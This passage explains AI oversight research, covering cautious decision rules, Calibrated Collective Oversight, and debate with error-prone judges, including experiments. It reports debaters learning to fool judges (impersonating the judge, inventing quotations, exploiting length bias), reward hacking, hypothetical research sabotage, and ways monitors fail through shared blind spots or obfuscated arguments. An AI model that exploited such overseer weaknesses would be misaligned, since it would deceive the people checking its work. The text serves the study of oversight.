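|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +50 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 30 | −50 | 0% | 67% | 33 |
| 50 | −150 | 0% | 40% | 60 |
| 100 | −400 | 0% | 20% | 80 |

In the second row, using two thirds of the answers falls 33 short of the best choice if all of them are right, and also 33 short if 30 are wrong. The drawback of escaping the trap is clearest in the last row, where every answer might be wrong and the rule still uses 20 of them, risking a loss of 80. Dividing the answers also assumes that harm shrinks with the share used. If a single bad answer could be fatal, using only a fifth of them lowers the chance of a disaster but not its severity.

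*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the same rule to an agent that knows only that its reward function lies in some set.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose a policy is worth 6 if the evaluator's errors are harmless and −5 if they aren't. Its largest regret is 5, against 6 for doing nothing, so minimax regret selects the policy. Now add a second policy worth −10 in the harmless case and 4 in the other. Minimax regret would never select it, but it raises the best available value in the bad case to 4. The first policy's largest regret becomes 9, while that of doing nothing stays at 6, so minimax regret now selects doing nothing. Manski doesn't think this is a good reason to reject minimax regret, since a unique minimax-regret choice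 is never dominated by another option. A more practical difficulty is that the choice may not be unique. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many decision rules minimise the largest regret, and they can recommend different policies from the same data.

### A robot that avoids both lava and gold

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use an error model to decide which possible reward functions to consider, then plan for the worst of them. The model assumes that a designer usually writes a reward function that works well in the settings they had in mind. The probability that they write a given function rises exponentially with the true value of the behaviour it produces in those settings. The robot uses this model to infer, from the function it received, which ones the designer might have meant.

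In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, with only dirt and grass in mind. The robot then meets lava. Any reward or penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the earlier maps, so the robot can't infer that lava is harmless. It samples reward functions that fit what the designer wrote and takes the route with the best worst case. Suppose that crossing the lava saves 2 points and that the sampled values for lava are −5, 0 and +5. In the worst case, crossing scores 3 points less than going round, so the robot goes round.

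This cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward function literally. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels, which made its uncertainty harder to work out.

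The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a giant pot of gold. They expect that the robot would use its uncertainty better by asking the designer further questions. Their simple error model treats the designer's errors as independent, and they leave systematic errors to future work.

A small version of the paralysis argument also came up in the experiments. Rewards have no natural zero, and the worst case depends on where the zero is set. If every sampled reward function gives the same option a value of 0, the robot will take that option unless another is better under all of them. Assigning zero to the starting position makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Assigning zero to the average behaviour from the original maps makes it fall back on something like that behaviour, which worked best in the tests.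 A cautious robot can therefore still be useful if its default behaviour is useful.

### An agent that asks a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent that can ask for help. The agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards, and it updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number β, then finds the plan with the best worst-case expected reward among them. The designer controls how many models the agent considers by choosing β. If five models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, an agent with β = 80% considers the first two, and one with β = 98% considers the first four.

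A mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, sometimes acts in the agent's place. The agent is more likely to defer when it thinks the mentor could get much more reward than its own cautious plan would. It always defers when every plan's worst-case reward is zero, the lowest possible, so it asks for help where it would otherwise be paralysed.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event (within a limit on how hard it is to compute whether it has happened), the list includes a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. The agent can't distinguish this model from the truth before the event, so a high enough β keeps the model in the set. Any plan that causes the event right away then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The designers don't have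 to describe the event, or even think of it, in advance.

β may need to be extremely close to 1. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial probability for the zero-reward model. If w is 1 in 100,000, keeping this bound below 1% requires a β above 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would raise w by ruling out many wrong models.

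Cohen and Hutter's result has substantial drawbacks. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave any unprecedented success to its mentor. The calculations are intractable except for very simple lists of models. The agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero, but there is no bound on how long either takes. The agent can still improve on its mentor's choices. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions and one yields twice as much reward, the agent learns to prefer that one.

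Later work studies how often such an agent has to ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of averaging them, so a 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. They prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if standard methods can learn how the mentor acts, an agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to environments with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes, where the agent also has to transfer what it learns between similar states.

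### Raising caution after a failure

Developers can also let experience set the level of caution. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). At each step, the main AI system scores the available actions for usefulness, and one of the actions is a safe default. Several weaker overseers also score each action. An action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between its score and the default's, ignoring the sign. CCO picks the action with the highest value of

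usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ is the level of caution. Suppose three overseers give the default 8, 8 and 7, and give another action 4, 7 and 9. The penalty is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The last overseer prefers the action to the default, but this still adds to the penalty, because CCO penalises any difference. If the action's usefulness is 9 and the default's is 2, CCO chooses the action when λ is below 1 and the default otherwise.

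The rule for adjusting λ comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, who developed it for robots and other systems that act on imperfect predictions:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and η is the step size. With a target failure rate of 5%, a failure raises λ by 0.95η and a success lowers it by 0.05η, so one failure raises λ as much as 19 successes lower it.

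Adding up these changes over T steps gives an exact equation:

average loss = target + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηT)

The average can stay above the target only if λ keeps rising. But above some level, which Overman and Bayati call λ̄, CCO always chooses the default. They assume the default is harmless, so the losses stop and λ falls. The final λ therefore can't exceed λ̄ + η, which gives the guarantee:

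average loss ≤ target + ((λ̄ − starting λ)/η + 1)/T

If λ̄ is 1, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the last term is 11/T. With a 5% target, the limit is 16% after 100 steps, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000.

This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, and it doesn't require the overseers to be accurate. But with poor overseers, CCO allows more failures and rejects more useful actions. If the penalty in the example were 0.01 instead of 7, λ would have to reach 700 before CCO rejected the action, which would take more than 7,000 failures. By then CCO would also reject nearly every useful action that the overseers could distinguish from the default. If they scored a harmful action exactly like the default, no value of λ would make CCO reject it. The proof rules this out by assuming that every departure from the default has some penalty, but that assumption would fail if all the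 overseers shared a blind spot.

The step size η also matters. In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot crossed a busy area while adjusting how far it kept from pedestrians. When η was close to zero, the robot's caution grew too slowly and it hit pedestrians.

### Tests in text-based games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the actions for usefulness. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each watching for one kind of problem, such as dishonesty or physical and emotional harm. The default action was the one with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The experiment used two games, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting.

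| Policy | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed fairly close to the targets, and Overman and Bayati attribute the excess at the 5% target to the short runs. Always taking the default reduced reward by 35% in the first game and 43% in the second. CCO recovered some of that reward. With a 15% target, there was no measurable loss in the first game, but reward in the second fell by 21% even at that target. The developer still has to decide how many failures are acceptable, as does anyone who sets an error allowance for debate, where two AI systems argue before a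 weaker judge.

These results test the controller more than the safety of the agent's choices. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 decided which actions were violations, and its judgments determined both the default and the losses. The default therefore scores 0% by construction, and the experiment can't reveal violations that this copy missed.

In a second experiment, on software tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned agent's rate of harmful changes close to the chosen targets.

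Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with a fixed λ in a simulation where an agent had to cross a landscape without harming animals, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In a 70-step winter test, the agent with a fixed λ stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while CCO visited 36. CCO did more harm than the fixed λ in winter but less in summer, when there was more harm to avoid. When the two methods were matched at violation rates of about 23%, CCO earned a reward of 70 and the fixed λ earned 62.

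### Failures that nobody notices

The guarantee limits recorded losses, so it depends on whoever records them. If their errors are random, the recorded failure rate is

false-negative rate + J × true failure rate

Here a false positive is a failure that the evaluator misses, a false negative is a success that it marks as a failure, and J is again one minus the sum of the two rates. If the evaluator misses half of all failures and has no false negatives, a 5% target allows a true failure rate of 10%. If it misses 90% of failures, the target allows a true failure rate of 50%.

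False alarms can cause paralysis again. If the evaluator wrongly marks 6% of harmless actions as failures, even the default's recorded failure rate will exceed a 5% target, and λ will keep rising until CCO chooses the default every time. A developer who knows both error rates can avoid this by raising the target. With 50% of failures missed and 6% false alarms, J is 0.44, so a recorded target of 6% + 0.44 × 5% = 8.2% would limit the true failure rate to 5%.

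This correction fails if the evaluator consistently misses a particular kind of failure, because CCO counts each of those failures as a success and becomes less cautious. Overman and Bayati prove that the effect of random noise in the losses shrinks over time if the noise averages zero, but a consistent bias can leave a permanent error as large as the bias. Late reports do less damage, since the bound on the average loss rises by only D/T if each loss arrives at most D steps late.

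### One disaster in a million steps

An average also doesn't show when the failures happen. With a 5% target, 950 successes lower λ by 47.5η, and 50 failures raise it by the same amount. An agent could therefore behave well for 950 steps and then fail 50 times in a row without exceeding the target. In the basic version, λ can fall below zero, and CCO then favours actions for being different from the default. Stopping λ at zero prevents this and limits how much past successes can offset later failures.

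The loss for any one step can't exceed 1, so the worst disaster counts no more than any other complete failure. One disaster in a million steps adds 0.0001 percentage points to the average loss. CCO also becomes more cautious only after a failure, which is too late if the failure is irreversible. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and say it should complement checks on individual actions. Those checks must rule out some actions before anyone has seen them fail, so the developer still has to decide which possibilities to take seriously.

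## Can debate work when the judge is wrong in unknown places?

Debate is one way to check an AI system's answer or proposed action before anyone relies on it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave more true, useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The hope is that a false answer will usually lose, because the opponent can point out what is wrong with it.

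Their first experiment used handwritten digits and a judge that saw only a few pixels of each image. When two agents competed to convince this judge, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But this judge only lacked information, and a judge with false beliefs is harder to help.

### One branch of a large tree

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a large program is safe. The program is safe only if ten parts of it are safe, each part is safe only if ten smaller claims are true, and so on. After four rounds of splitting, there are 10,000 small questions. A person could answer any one of them, but answering them all would take too long.

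In a debate, Alice defends the claim that the program is safe and Bob attacks it. Bob names which of the ten parts he thinks is unsafe. Alice splits her defence of that part into ten smaller claims, and Bob picks one. After four choices they reach a single small question, and a person's answer settles the debate.

If the program is unsafe, at least one of the ten parts is unsafe, and a skilled Bob will pick an unsafe one. The same is true at each level, so he ends on a false claim. If the program is safe, he has no false claim to pick. One human answer can therefore replace 10,000, provided that the debaters know which claims are false. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the game of Go. A single game follows only one path through the possible moves, but if the players are strong, it is still evidence about which moves were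 best.

Irving and colleagues describe the gain using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Direct judging can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Debate between perfect players can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

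Later work reduces the demands on the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is, even if those judgements vary randomly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of transcript bits the judge needs to inspect grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a constant amount of reading.

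This efficiency also makes debate fragile. A judge who is right 99.9% of the time is still wrong on about ten of the 10,000 small questions. If Bob knows where one of those mistakes is, he can steer the debate to it and defeat a true claim. Alice can win with a false claim if the judge accepts every false answer Bob could steer the debate to.

### A budget of rewritten answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to make debate withstand such errors without knowing where they are. It assumes only that there aren't too many of them:

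Pr(the human is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution giving how often each question comes up, and ε is the error budget. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions whose total share of μ is at most ε. The debate then proceeds as usual. If it ends on a question in this set, Bob, but not Alice, can replace the human's answer with any other. Otherwise, the human's answer counts.

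This rule protects against false claims because Bob can choose the exact set of questions the human gets wrong. If Alice's claim is false, he can correct those answers and win as he would before a perfect judge. But Bob can also change correct answers, so Alice can win with a true claim only if her argument holds under every possible set of errors within the budget.

The proposal combines an error model, which gives the number of mistakes the judge makes, with a worst-case assumption about where those mistakes are. Developers could in principle measure the number. The proposal resembles the earlier assumption that at most two of ten accepted answers are wrong, except that an opponent now searches for the most damaging pattern of mistakes.

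Suppose there are 10,000 equally weighted questions and the budget is 1%, so Bob can rewrite 100 answers.

| What Alice's claim rests on | Rewrites Bob needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers, all of them necessary | 1 | Falls |
| Five answers, any one of them sufficient | 5 | Falls |
| 100 non-overlapping supports, any one sufficient | 100 | Falls |
| 101 non-overlapping supports, any one sufficient | 101 | Stands |
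| 200 favourable answers, any 50 of them sufficient | 151 | Stands |

A support here is a group of answers that would establish the claim by itself. If no two supports share an answer, each rewrite can break only one support, so at least one of the 101 remains intact after 100 rewrites. The last row shows that supports can overlap if there are enough spare favourable answers. After 100 rewrites, Alice still has 100 favourable answers and needs only 50.

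The claim about the program's safety would fail this test even if it were true, because it depends on all 10,000 answers and Bob has to change only one. The developer could check each part of the program in several separate ways, but Bob can use all his changes on one part, so every part would need at least 101 separate checks. If the parts can't share checks, 10,000 questions are enough for only 99 parts. So the rule suits claims that many pieces of evidence support independently, but it is much harder to use for long chains of reasoning in which every step matters.

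Alice can lose even if her claim is true, because it may have too little redundant support. She might even fail to establish either a claim or its opposite. That may be acceptable when a developer is deciding whether to release an AI system, because the developer can wait if the system's safety is unproven.

Irving states the result for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters could consider only error patterns they can describe efficiently. Irving thinks something meaningful would still hold in that case but isn't confident.

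### Which questions count towards the budget?

The main difficulty is choosing μ. It could be the distribution of questions people ordinarily answer, or the distribution of questions that debates end on after the debaters have been trained. Irving warns that these could be very different, because skilled debaters may steer towards strange questions that people answer badly.

Suppose people are wrong about 100 of the 10,000 questions, and trained debaters steer nine debates out of ten to those 100. The human error rate is then 1% on ordinary questions but 90% in debates. If Bob's budget is 1% of ordinary questions, he can include all 100 in his set. Including them protects against false claims, but it also lets him overturn every argument that ends on one of those questions, so Alice could rarely win with a true claim. If his budget is 1% of the questions that debates reach, he can cover only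 a small share of the mistakes, so the assumption behind the guarantee is false.

A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make an ordinary debate safe. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters end on, whereas they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In either case, they have to assume something about how often people are wrong on those questions. If they measure the errors on questions from debates, they would need to measure them again as training changes the debaters.

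### A saved copy of Bob

Even if developers knew μ, Bob couldn't write down his set, because that would mean marking every possible question. Irving gets around this with a device from cross-examination, a version of debate that checks debaters for consistency. A saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, represents the set:

1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The program saves a copy of Bob at that moment.
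3. It draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff whether to reject the human's answer to each, resetting him after every question.
4. If Cliff doesn't reject too many, Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a small question, the program asks Cliff about it, and Bob may rewrite the answer if Cliff rejects it.

Resetting Cliff prevents him from changing his choices in response to earlier questions. Checking his rejection rate requires no human answers, so the sample can be large. If the limit is 1% and the program draws 10,000 questions, Cliff should reject about 100 of them. If he rejected 2%, the count would be about 200, far more than chance would explain.

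The unsolved problem is that Cliff must work out his whole strategy before the debate begins. He has to know which of a vast number of small questions will matter, including questions that come up only after several rounds of splitting. Building up his choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree might help, but Irving doesn't know how to do this. A developer can't just split the budget evenly between two branches, because both may depend on some of the same questions.

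### How large should the budget be?

In a comment on the proposal, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and that if they also know μ, they can use these answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. If an expert team checked 300 randomly drawn answers and found no mistakes, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. This check would miss any mistakes that the experts shared.

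The other reply was to set the budget by what keeps the AI system competitive. Developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its work, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". The method measures how much error the work can tolerate, which may be less than people's actual error rate. If the work can tolerate a 1% budget but people are wrong 3% of the time, Bob can't correct all their mistakes.

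Wei Dai's second objection was an analogy in which an oracle replaces the human. The oracle always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, a question that no general method can answer. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and Bob may change the oracle's answers for a limited share of all possible programs. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny share of the total, so he can change all of them. Alice will then lose unless she can prove her claim without the oracle, even though the oracle itself never makes a mistake.

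Irving's reply covered only how to set the budget, so the exchange leaves this objection unanswered. The objection applies beyond exotic mathematics. Suppose μ covers a million questions on all subjects and the budget is 1%, so Bob can rewrite 10,000 answers. If only 2,000 questions bear on the safety of a certain program, he can rewrite all of their answers and defeat any argument based on them, however many separate supports it has.

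One possible remedy is to set a separate budget for each subject. With a budget of 1% of the 2,000 relevant questions, Bob could rewrite only 20 answers, so 21 separate supports would be enough. But the developer would have to assume that people are wrong about at most 1% of the questions in every subject. That is a much stronger assumption than an average of 1% over all subjects, and it is least plausible for new subjects that few people understand.

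Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple, since people make more mistakes when they are tired, when a task is hard for them or when someone is manipulating them. A more detailed error model could reserve worst-case treatment for the conditions in which people are least reliable. Irving's proposal allows for this, because its error budget is for errors in unknown places and developers can use other means to handle the errors they can locate.

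### What a debate safety case needs

Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, work out what else debate would need in practice. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research and worries that it might sabotage the work, for instance by inventing results. The argument needs four claims to be true:

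- Training has made the debaters good at the game.
- Good play leads to correct outputs in all but a small share of cases.
- The error rate stays low while the system is in use, because training continues.
- The errors that remain can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on human input. As with a reward model, a model that imitates human judges would decide most of the debates, so developers would need evidence that people's systematic errors are limited and that the imitation adds few of its own. They could compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. The imitation might also deliberately misrepresent people's judgments, perhaps by colluding with the system in training, so developers would have to show that it is unable to do so.

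Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They leave out questions that involve value judgements, where they expect more bias. They also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Irving's budget develops this idea.

For the remaining errors, the sketch assumes the worst case, in which every error does as much damage as possible, because nobody knows where the judges will fail or what the consequences would be. It then argues that the stakes are low, meaning that a small number of bad actions could not be disastrous. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

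Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.5%, and sabotage would take at least 20 bad actions. One run allows about five, which is too few. Four runs would allow about 20, which would be enough if the agent could coordinate its actions across them, and the resets matter because they prevent this. The error rate must also hold within each run, because an average over many runs, like the one CCO controls, would allow a burst of failures in a single run.

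Before anyone uses the paper, a "checker" version of the model debates it several times, and the developers accept the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debates adds little protection if the judges share a false belief, because a false paper that passes once will probably pass every time.

The sketch doesn't cover settings where a few errors could be catastrophic. Even for low-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument.

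Debate can fail for a reason unrelated to the judge's beliefs. In an obfuscated argument, a debater gives a long, complicated case for a false claim, and neither side can find the flaw. Bob then has nothing specific to attack, and a budget for rewriting answers helps him little because he doesn't know which answers matter. The problem appeared in experiments Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, where people debated physics problems. The safety case relies on a protocol from *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in which Alice proposes smaller claims and Bob assigns each a probability. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that this would avoid the problem if small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said there is still no good solution.

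### Does the critic know more than the judge?

Irving's rule assumes that Bob can find the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge when both can see the whole problem. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic who could agree or disagree. The weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

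They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had checked the answer independently rather than only summarising what the debaters said.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
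|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the false-negative rate about the same, so Youden's index J rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10. Some of the improvement depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

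Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks what the critic says. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two, the experiment can't show whether either condition matters by itself. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models.

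In 94–99% of cases, the judge reached the same verdict after only the critic's opening statement as after the full debate, so further rounds of argument added almost nothing. A single critique is very different from a debate that descends through many levels of a tree, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument. These results therefore support using a second opinion more than they support the theory of long debates.

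### Judges who start with false beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. The five experiments had 507 human participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

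People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. If they were equally accurate whichever statement was true, J rose from about −0.17 to +0.15, enough to reverse the direction of training if the errors were random. But the percentages imply that only about 92 people read a debate, too few to be sure that their final accuracy was better than guessing. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

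Combining verdicts helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the participants after the debate did not improve accuracy further. In this experiment, individuals who were at least 85% confident were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts.

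AI judges gained less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed judges to hold a false belief, debate seldom corrected it. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% correct to 20.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions also told judges to revise the belief if the arguments were strong enough, so some may have kept it because they were told to adopt it.

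Voudouris, Witte and Akata have proposed juries of varied judges as a defence against shared errors. In Carro and colleagues' tests, enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of a seven-judge panel of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't help panels of copies of one model.

The researchers in these experiments assigned the debaters statements to argue for, so the debaters couldn't search for the claims on which people are easiest to fool. Carro and colleagues note that the results therefore describe average cases, not the worst case.

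### A success rate close to guessing

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap between judge and debaters widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had 13 language models play both debater and judge in three-round debates, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. They measured each model's skill in each role with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and compared these with the model's general rating on a public leaderboard.

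On a dataset of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, and on the fourth neither skill improved much. This suggests that judges may benefit more from general progress than dishonest debaters do. However, the strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o, and the trend may not continue with much more persuasive models.

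Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a trusted model could oversee a stronger one, possibly through intermediate steps in which each newly trusted model oversees the next. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, they put the chance of successful oversight at 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. Debate's figure is much higher only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is almost no improvement over chance.

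### Training debaters against a judge

None of these experiments trained the debaters, so they couldn't test whether training would lead debaters to the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did train them, using scores from an AI judge (RLAIF). A single model learned to play both Alice, who solved a maths problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge, a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout training, voted eight times on whether the answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

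Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. Her accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and Alice's peak without Bob. The stable accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

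These results depended on a word limit for Bob. In early runs without one, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. This is close to what Irving feared, except that Bob exploited the judge's taste in style instead of steering towards particular questions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

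When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, Bob began to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level of debates with the stronger judge. The extra turn helped here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' tests, perhaps because training had taught Bob to bluff.

In a separate test, they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured. He improved slowly, even though a version of Bob trained to judge the solutions directly became accurate. Bob could learn which solutions were wrong but had trouble persuading the judge. Irving's rule would let Bob overrule such a judge, within his budget, instead of having to persuade it. He didn't have that option in any of these experiments.

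## How should scores from an error-prone judge be corrected?

The equation behind the training-time corrections can also correct the pass rate that a judge reports for a finished system. The usual training loop cancels much of the correction, but the full correction applies to a reported pass rate and can change it considerably.

### From the reported rate to the true one

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and a share t of a system's answers is good. The judge will report a pass rate of

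0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.7t

If it reports 62%, then t = (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.60, so the true pass rate is 60%. For any judge,

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / J

where J is again the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad ones accepted. Rogan and Gladen derived this correction for medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease.

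The raw score is biased in a predictable direction. This judge overrates systems that are right less than two thirds of the time and underrates better ones. This makes systems look more alike. For example, true rates of 60% and 80% are reported as 62% and 76%.

### How much the developer has to know

The correction gives a single number only if the developer knows both error rates exactly. If the developer knows only that the judge accepts between 10% and 30% of bad answers, the true rate could be anywhere from (0.62 − 0.30)/0.60 = 53% to (0.62 − 0.10)/0.80 = 65%. The table treats the reported 62% as exact and shows how the range changes with what the developer knows.

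| What the developer knows about the judge | Possible true pass rates |
|---|---|
| It accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones | 60% |
| It accepts 90% of good answers and 17–23% of bad ones | 58–62% |
| It accepts 90% of good answers and 10–30% of bad ones | 53–65% |
| It accepts at most 30% of bad answers | 46–100% |
| Nothing | 0–100% |

In the last row, the score doesn't rule out any true pass rate. Every answer could be good, with the judge rejecting 38% of good answers, or every answer could be bad, with the judge accepting 62% of bad ones. A plain worst-case assumption therefore makes the test useless. But the fourth row shows that a limit on false positives is enough to guarantee a minimum true pass rate, so a developer who cares only about that minimum doesn't need to know how many good answers the judge rejects.

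Human labels can narrow the range. If a developer finds 60 bad answers and the judge accepts 12 of them, the interval for the rate at which it accepts bad answers is roughly 10% to 30%. With 600 bad answers and 120 acceptances, the interval is about 17% to 23%. If the developer requires a pass rate of 55% before release, the point estimate of 60% meets the requirement. The worst case is 53% with 60 labeled bad answers, which is too low, but it rises to 58% with 600, which is enough.

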